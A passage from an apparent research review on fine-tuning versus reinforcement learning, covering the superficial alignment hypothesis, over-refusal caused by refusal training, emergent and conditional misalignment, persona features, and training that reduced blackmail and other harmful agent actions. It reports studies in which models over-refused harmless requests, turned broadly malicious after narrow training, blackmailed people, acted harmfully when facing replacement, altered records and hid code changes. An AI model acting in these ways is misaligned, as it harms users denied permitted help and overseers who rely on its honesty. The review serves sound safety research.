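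A small dataset can therefore be enough to teach a conversational style but not to reach the best accuracy on a particular task. In a later summary of this work, Raghavendra writes that a little SFT gives a model the habit of reasoning in steps, and that more SFT helps further, but each gain takes a lot of resources. The team did not measure whether the base models could solve the same problems given many attempts, so the falling error rate doesn't show whether the model learned new kinds of steps or became more reliable at steps it could already do.

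### How much information does a pretrained model need?

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis disagreed partly because nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure. They treat a task T as a collection of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. The task's complexity at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

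C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, it may be much shorter. Its minimum length is then C(T, δ | θ), and the difference between this and the minimum length without the weights is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis becomes that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

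No general method can find the shortest program, so the team built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before use, and others contained the weights of a small trained adapter. Code in standard Python libraries didn't count towards the length.

They compressed the prompts and examples using the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model already predicts well takes very few bits. The answer "Paris." in the earlier example had an SFT loss of 4.49 before training, which is about 6.5 bits.

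The resulting programs were very short. On their own, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 545-byte program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. For English to French translation, 499 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. The best instruction-following scores required a little over 1.25 megabytes, still far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

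The common scale shows that the older arguments from prompts, small datasets and small adapters describe the same thing at different program lengths. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters among the longest.

The fact that fine-tuning's changes can be compressed is a weak argument that fine-tuning changes little. Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that these changes can be stored in about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits, or 100 times the size of the GSM8K training data.

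The new definition mostly restates the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. Both sides accept that a few examples bring a large gain and that the best scores require more examples. The definition includes the target score, so adaptation can count as superficial when the target is 72% but not when it is 90%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to choose a cut-off.

In 2025, Chen, Perin and colleagues counted as superficial only what a model can gain by training its output layer, and found that mathematics needs more than that. In response, Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that other programs of similar length score higher, and they see no reason to restrict the term to the output layer. The two groups disagree about the definition of "superficial", but the earlier finding about mathematics still stands.

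The measure is limited as evidence about learning in two ways. The team did not estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they could not calculate how much information pretraining had supplied. The measure also ignores running time, so if a few lines of code ran RL against an automatic checker for a month, the result would count as superficial however much the model learned.

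The team's results suggest that post-training does add information about the task. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. By the paper's definition, a model that needs a shorter program for the same score holds more information about the task. SmolLM3 also scored higher after post-training (82.8%) than the pretrained version did with any program tried (at most 58.4%). The post-training data included GSM8K's training set, which may explain part of both results.

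### How much of the network has to change?

A short program can change every parameter, so the number of parameters has to be tested separately. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only a handful of numbers, each scaling a fixed random change to many of the network's layers.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K after RL | GSM8K after SFT |
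|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. SFT worked best with at least a million parameters, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because the SFT loss covers every token of a demonstration, including details of wording that don't affect the result. In RL, each answer is scored right or wrong, so the model has far less to learn.

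The claim that few parameters need to change therefore holds better for RL than for SFT. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a second set of results in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained, so much of the 15-point gain in the first set may reflect the prompt and answer format. The model had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that training 13 parameters can turn a base model into an assistant.

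Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined where SFT changes a network. They compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures equals 1 when two models represent a set of inputs in the same pattern. For OLMo 2 32B, it stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 in the last. In models the team fine-tuned itself, the weights also changed most near the output.

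The layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones where change is most useful, so that pattern doesn't show that SFT only adjusts how a model words its answers. Zhao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters in different parts of the network and tested them on GSM8K. In OLMo 2 7B, training only the upper-middle fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy, against 28% for all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, against 19% for all layers. If SFT needed to change only the wording, training the top layers should have been enough.

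The exact gains may be unreliable. The best result for OLMo 2 32B was 32%, lower than for the 7B model, so something in the training or scoring probably lowered the larger model's result. The team also swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models, but the example they give changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers hold an ability.

### Does the model learn anything new?

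SFT can teach a model new facts, although it does so slowly and can damage older knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and fine-tuned the model on a simple question about each, such as which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. They then asked questions that required both the new fact and an old one, such as who that artist's father is. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%.

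A copy that had first learned to answer such questions in steps scored 27% before training on the news and 55% after. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model use new knowledge. But this copy gained 28 points and the first model gained 25, so most of the copy's advantage existed before it was trained on the news.

Skills are harder to classify than facts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to produce behaviour it is already capable of from training that expands the range of behaviour it can produce. It argues that SFT can do either, because good demonstrations may contain behaviour that the model would not have produced itself.

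Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, looked for new skills in the combinations of words that affect a model's predictions. They masked different words in a prompt and measured how the model's confidence in the answer changed. In one example, "laws", "of" and "motion" together raised the score for the token "acceleration" by 0.41, and this effect disappeared if any of the three was missing. They call such an effect an interaction.

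Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions between words during LoRA fine-tuning of five models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3 families, on data for emotion recognition, legal reasoning and general instructions. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, SFT removed many interactions among large numbers of words that largely cancelled each other out. The few new ones that appeared in this stage were fairly reliable. Later training added many more of the complicated, cancelling kind, and as these increased, the gap between training and test loss widened. They conclude that SFT mostly removes noise briefly and then overfits.

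The timing is useful for deciding when to stop training, but the study is weaker evidence that SFT rarely teaches anything new. All of the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't cover the step from base model to assistant. It also counts an interaction as generalisable only if a different model has it too. If that other model hasn't learned the task, a useful new skill would fail this test just as noise would.

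*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measures what a model represents separately from what it answers. It trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations and compares the probe's output with the model's own answers. One test uses true and false statements containing "not", such as "Lyon is not in Spain". In the scores below, 0 is chance and 4.54 is perfect separation. A negative score means the model tended to rate false statements as truer.

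| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Both base models contained the information needed to judge negated statements, but used it poorly in their answers. SFT largely fixed this. The change went beyond tone, because a model that gets negation wrong is of little use for judging statements. Laubrock then combined layers from the base and SFT versions and traced the improvement mainly to layers 9 to 16, in the first half of the network.

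SFT also changed some of the representations. When Laubrock copied the SFT model's activations for the statement itself into the base version of OLMo 2 at layer 12, the base model gained 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same kind of copying transferred at most 23%, so more of the change was in how the model used the statement to answer.

Another experiment shows how far a small number of demonstrations can shift a judgement. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 judgements of whether a German news text was written by a person or an AI. One version of the model was trained on correct labels and another on random labels, so both could learn the answer format but only the first could learn to tell human text from AI text. A score of 0 again means chance performance.

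| Texts to judge | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Other news texts from the same source | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Probes could already separate human from AI texts in the base model, and SFT taught the model to use that information in its answers, including for kinds of text that weren't in the training data. But on chat messages, the same training made the model's judgements worse than chance. The features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it the same way in chats, and the model's errors on chats matched those of a probe trained on news.

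## Do refusals and values taught by example generalise?

Laubrock's model misjudged chat messages because it relied on cues it had learned from news. The same can happen when developers use SFT to teach a model how to behave. Good conduct in the demonstrations often coincides with something incidental, such as a certain word in the request, and the model may learn to respond to that instead.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse violent requests and answer ordinary ones. If every violent request in the training data contains a word like "kill" and no ordinary request does, the model could learn to refuse requests that would cause harm or to refuse requests that contain alarming words. Both rules give the same SFT loss. They differ on requests such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), which a model following the second rule would refuse.

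### Refusing harmless requests

Fine-tuning on examples of refusal can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary demonstrations and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The models learned to handle most harmful requests safely but also refused many harmless ones that contained alarming words. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 34% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% partway through training.

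Lu and colleagues explain this with Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which training on one prompt affects the response to another in proportion to the two prompts' similarity within the network. They found that harmful prompts and harmless prompts with alarming words were very similar by this measure, and that SFT barely changed this. Each training example of refusing a harmful request therefore also made the model more likely to refuse similar harmless ones.

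To address this, they add a training stage before ordinary SFT, using 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. This stage trains the network's lower layers to produce similar activations for prompts from the same group and different activations for prompts from opposite groups, so it contrasts two kinds of prompt rather than two answers.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding the harmless lookalikes to the SFT data. The table averages the results on four benchmarks of harmless prompts and leaves out a fifth, XSTest, because its prompts were in the training data.

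| Model | Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 77.5% | 72% |
| | SFT with lookalikes added | 77.5% | 77% |
| | contrast stage, then SFT | 88.3% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 72.0% | 95% |
| | SFT with lookalikes added | 77.5% | 95% |
| | contrast stage, then SFT | 88.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 81.8% | 93% |
| | SFT with lookalikes added | 81.8% | 91% |
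| | contrast stage, then SFT | 91.5% | 91% |

Adding the lookalikes to the SFT data helped only one of the three models on these benchmarks. The models trained this way still refused 16–26% of the XSTest prompts, even though they had trained on those prompts. The contrast stage worked much better, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's scores by 2 to 6 points on each of five knowledge tests, and a judge model slightly preferred the answers the two larger models gave without it.

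Models can over-refuse even when they aren't trained on refusal demonstrations. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) penalised harmful answers instead of giving models refusals to copy, and the models still over-refused. Models probably learn to associate alarming words with harm partly during pretraining, so changing the wording of the refusals can't remove that association.

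### Stock openings and familiar styles

Refusals in training data tend to open in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". Suppose a base model gives the first token of a 20-token refusal a probability of 0.001, but gives each later token 0.8 because the opening makes the rest easy to predict. The first token then accounts for 62% of the loss. SFT can remove most of the loss by teaching the model how refusals begin, without teaching it much about what makes content harmful.

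In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training is often shallow, with its effect concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Lin and colleagues similarly found that base and tuned models differ most near the start of an answer.

Fine-tuning can also make refusals depend on the style of a request. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmless requests that shared a style. The model became less likely to refuse harmful requests in that style, perhaps because it had learned to associate the style with good intentions. Adding a few safety examples in the same style largely prevented the problem. The finding fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but other experiments show that imitation can change a model much more deeply.

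### Bad code and bad character

SFT can teach more than wording, and its effects can spread well beyond the task in the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes praised dictators, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

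A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites misalignment rates of 20% on eight questions that the team selected for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions that it fixed in advance. The 6% rate is therefore the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

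Models trained on secure code did not show this behaviour. It also largely disappeared when the team kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests to say the code was for a security course. The answers were nearly identical, so the apparent intent behind them must have mattered.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the result to other subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. GPT-4o without safety training was affected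 about as much, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing earlier refusals.

Imitation isn't necessary either. Wang and colleagues got the same effect from RL that rewarded incorrect answers.

Training on insecure code doesn't make every model misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. In the affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment results from training for too long and that developers can avoid it by stopping earlier.

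Early stopping looks useful, but the researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant misalignment, which could miss a small change. The size threshold also doesn't hold for other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

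### Why does a narrow lesson spread?

The leading explanation is that the model learns what kind of author would give the demonstrated answers. In pretraining, it learns to imitate many kinds of author. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write as a malicious author, every bad answer in the training set becomes more likely at once, which lowers the loss. The model then also becomes more likely to behave as that author would in situations the training set doesn't cover.

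Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to its code being written by a careful author and 1% to a malicious one. The careful author leaves a security flaw in 5% of programs, and the malicious one in 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the malicious author rises to 15% after one flawed program, 77% after two and 98% after three. If the user asks for flawed code for a course, a careful author is as likely as a malicious one to supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example shows how training on the same code can have different effects depending on what the user requested.

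Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to pretraining documents about villains and domination.

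Nadaf tested whether the structure behind misaligned answers exists before the bad training starts. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nadaf compared activations for identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one, and extracted the directions in which they differed. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

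This is good evidence that the structure can cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that blocking the structure prevents only broad misalignment, because the model failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. The original control experiment also didn't replicate in this model. Training on insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the version for a security course led to 4.5–8.0%.

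Other explanations remain possible. Updates that help with the narrow task may also change unrelated behaviour, which would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that misalignment appears late. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model loses its ability to keep different characters apart, and proposes testing this by using training that preserves the ability and checking whether misalignment still occurs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will draw misaligned answers afterwards. Anthropic describes character selection as important to how AI assistants behave, but is less confident that it explains everything.

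Good behaviour taught by example can generalise in the same way. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 500 ordinary demonstrations and 500 safe responses to a single kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal activity. The model also became safer in other categories, including ones the team had filtered out of the training data.

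A model that simply refused more often would also score better on that test. But the team had written the safe responses according to different ethical theories, and the models picked up these theories too, which a general habit of refusing wouldn't explain. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with statements that judge actions by their results than with statements about following moral rules.

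### When good examples hide a bad lesson

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal on their tests, and training on a similar number of correct health answers left only 0.5% of its responses misaligned.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how complete such repairs are. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

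They then mixed insecure code with examples of helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the instructions asked for the answer in a code format. Some misalignment in code-like contexts also remained after later training on 10,000 good conversations. The model trained on code for a security course, which had looked safe in the original study, was misaligned when questions resembled its training prompts.

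In these mixtures, the model can use the context to predict when to behave badly, so it can fit both the good and the bad examples without changing how it behaves in general. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of request, so their models had no such cue. Misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that good data can confine bad behaviour to a context without removing it.

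### Teaching the reasons

If examples leave the rule unclear, developers can state it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models trained on examples alone have to reverse-engineer the desired behaviour. OpenAI gave a model its written safety policies and had it reason about them while answering prompts, then removed the policies from the prompts and used the resulting examples for SFT. The fine-tuned model therefore had to recall the policies and apply them. OpenAI then trained it with RL, using a reward model that was given the policies.

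OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, and that the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. But o1 also reasons at length before answering and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison can't show how much the written policies contributed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets to try to stop it from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated dilemmas where it worked as an autonomous agent. They compared how often it still took such actions after training on each dataset.

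| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI avoids the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

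The last dataset is the least like the test, since the user makes the decision and the AI only gives advice. It also led to the best overall behaviour on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from the test it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two. They got explanations by giving the model that wrote the demonstrations extra instructions about honesty, transparency and deference to people, which may have changed its decisions as well. In the advice dataset, the crucial step was having Claude rewrite each answer to match its constitution, a document that describes its intended character. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions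 was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separates them better by keeping the demonstrations identical. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was first trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability. Another was trained on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the preferences from the same demonstrations. The first went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

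Li and colleagues then used the method to try to reduce harmful actions by agents. Their demonstrations were short conversations, but they tested the model on long tasks with software tools, in which it came across information that it might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
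| Documents explaining the principles, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row tests only the SFT stage of OpenAI's method. The explanatory documents also weren't strictly necessary. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions without them. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given score, but that comparison leaves out the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves.

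Li and colleagues also compared documents that gave five rules with longer versions that added either the reasons for the rules or many subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Reasons worked better than subrules at reducing how often the model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

### What decides how far a lesson spreads?

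The cheese experiment shows that when demonstrations fit several rules, a model's earlier training can determine which one it learns. Developers can change that earlier training, as Li and colleagues did, or choose demonstrations that rule out the other rules. For example, a harmless request containing the word "kill" would help the model separate harm from alarming words, while more violent requests containing it would not. However, 250 such harmless requests did little to reduce over-refusal when Lu and colleagues mixed them into a much larger SFT dataset. They did far more in a stage that trained the model specifically to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones.

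Varied training data helps by breaking up accidental patterns that nobody thought to test. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to RL training prompts in which users made harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. Behaviour in the agent dilemmas still improved faster than with the original prompts, perhaps because safe behaviour no longer appeared only in plain conversation.

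Developers can't vary everything in their training examples. After making progress on reducing blackmail, Anthropic tested AI agents in other simulated workplaces, where the agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

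## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

If every training example follows the same rule, a model can learn to apply that rule without learning to read it from the prompt. A widely cited paper from January 2025 reported that SFT leads to this kind of memorisation and RL doesn't, and its title has become a slogan.

### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt included the new values. In the second, a navigation task, the model had to follow written directions through city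 streets. It learned to choose compass moves such as "northeast" in training but had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

All the runs started from a checkpoint already trained with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing power. The table shows results under the new rules. The card game scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of individual moves that were correct.

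| Task under new rules | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The same thing happened when the images changed but the rules stayed the same. After training on routes in New York, the model had to navigate in other cities. RL raised its score there from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

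In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT on answers alone, the model solved 71% of games under the training rule and none under a new one. After RL, it solved 92% and 76%. But the RL model had started with a little SFT on written reasoning, which the answers-only model never saw.

The slogan also omits how much RL's gains in the original study depended on repeated checking and prior SFT. During RL, a checker commented on each attempt and the model could try again. RL raised the text card game score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one. Without any SFT, the model rambled and RL made no progress. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule.

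### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer from mathematics to other subjects, which matters more in practice. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning. For RL, they checked only the final answers.

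| Average of four tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper's table gives RL's average on other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores beside it average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics transferred fairly well to other reasoning. The large difference is in the last row, where the model's score fell by more than half after SFT. In an example from Huan and colleagues, the SFT model was asked to write a resignation email and approached it like a competition problem, repeatedly writing "Wait" and "Alternatively".

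Some of this loss seems to occur because the model doesn't give answers in the expected form. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise false claims, the SFT model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The questions call for "yes" or "no", so guessing would score about 50. A score of 2.3 probably means the scoring software rarely found a usable answer.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models and found that those trained with RL generally transferred better. The models differ in many ways besides training method, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

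### Errors that build up

One proposed explanation for RL's advantage is exposure bias: an SFT model trains on the demonstrator's text but in use has to continue its own. Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010, in work on imitation in general. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step when the demonstrator took all the earlier ones. When the model takes every step itself, they proved that

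expected mistakes ≤ the demonstrator's mistakes + T²ε

The square appears because one mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where the model may go wrong at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and a perfect demonstrator, the model averages 0.1 mistakes on the demonstrator's text. On its own text, if it never recovers from the first mistake, it averages 4.9, and the bound is 10. Doubling the task's length raises that average almost fourfold, to 18.8.

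RL trains on the model's own text, including its mistakes, so the model can learn to recover from them. But the bound is for the worst case, and a model that recovers after a single bad step averages only about 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps.

Accumulating errors also can't explain why scores collapse when a rule changes, because they would do just as much harm under the old rule. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT, it solved 98% of puzzles when the moves had their usual names but none when the prompt gave them new names, even though the puzzles were not longer or harder.

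### Distance from the starting model

Another explanation is that SFT changes the model more than the task requires. The model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so a larger change is more likely to cause forgetting, where the model gets worse at tasks the training data don't cover.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in its own style 30% of the time, correctly in a teacher's style 0.1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. RL could raise the probabilities of both kinds of correct answer in proportion until the model is always right, and the KL divergence from the new model to the old one would then be 1.2. SFT on the teacher's answer could also make the model always right, but the divergence would be 6.9 because the model would have to switch to a style it almost never used.

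Huan and colleagues measured this kind of drift. After SFT on solutions without long reasoning, the divergence from the base model was 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on IFEval's instructions, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 after RL. Lin and colleagues cite similar work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL and moved the model's output distribution further.

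It is less clear that the distance itself causes the loss. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal activations had moved on the tasks that need little reasoning.

| Training | Shift in activations | Average score on these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT with long reasoning | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT without long reasoning | 113.7 | 29.0 |

The first two models moved almost equally far, but their scores differ by 32 points. The model that moved three times as far scored higher than the other SFT model. The shift reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it may miss the changes that matter.

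Lin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point during SFT. The penalty helped somewhat when instructions changed, but less than varying the training prompts did, and it sometimes lowered scores on the original task and on harder puzzles.

### An implicit reward for improbable answers

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trace the problem to the SFT loss, which they rewrite as a form of RL. Let y* be the demonstrated answer to a prompt. SFT changes the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y*). RL averages over the model's own answers, each weighted by its score r:

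Σ_y π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y)

To make this sum equal the SFT update, give every answer except y* a score of zero, and let

r(y*) = 1 / π(y*)

Only one term is left, π(y*) · (1/π(y*)) · ∇ log π(y*), which is ∇ log π(y*). SFT is therefore equivalent to RL in which the demonstrated answer's score is one divided by its probability. A demonstrated answer with a probability of 0.5 scores 2, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 1,000. All other answers score 0, even if they are correct.

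Wu and colleagues argue that these huge scores destabilise training and make the model overfit to rare wordings. They cancel the 1/π by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, which takes one extra line of code:

L = −Σ sg(p_t) · log p_t

Here p_t is the probability of the demonstrated token at position t, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats that factor as a constant. They call the method dynamic fine-tuning.

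SFT raises a demonstrated token's logit by the step size times 1 − p_t, and the new loss multiplies this by p_t. When p_t is 0.5, the increase falls from 0.5 to 0.25 times the step size, and when p_t is 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01 times the step size. The model therefore learns very little from tokens it was unlikely to write.

The team trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

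| Model | Before training | SFT | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

The gains are large, but the explanation for them is open to doubt. A score of 1,000 is less dangerous than it sounds, because it only compensates for the model writing that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The resulting push on a logit can never exceed the step size.

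The new loss also has a different optimum, because its gradient is that of the probability p_t rather than its logarithm. Like RL with right-or-wrong scores, it pushes the model towards always giving the most common answer. This makes the model more decisive, which helps on tests like these, where the team sampled each answer at a temperature of 1. It should also make the model's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. Since both training and testing used mathematics, these results don't show better transfer to other subjects.

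Another drawback, Yu and colleagues point out, is that losses that favour high-probability tokens reinforce the model's existing predictions and weaken the signal from new facts. A developer who wants to teach a model new material needs it to learn from low-probability tokens.

### Training prompts that never change

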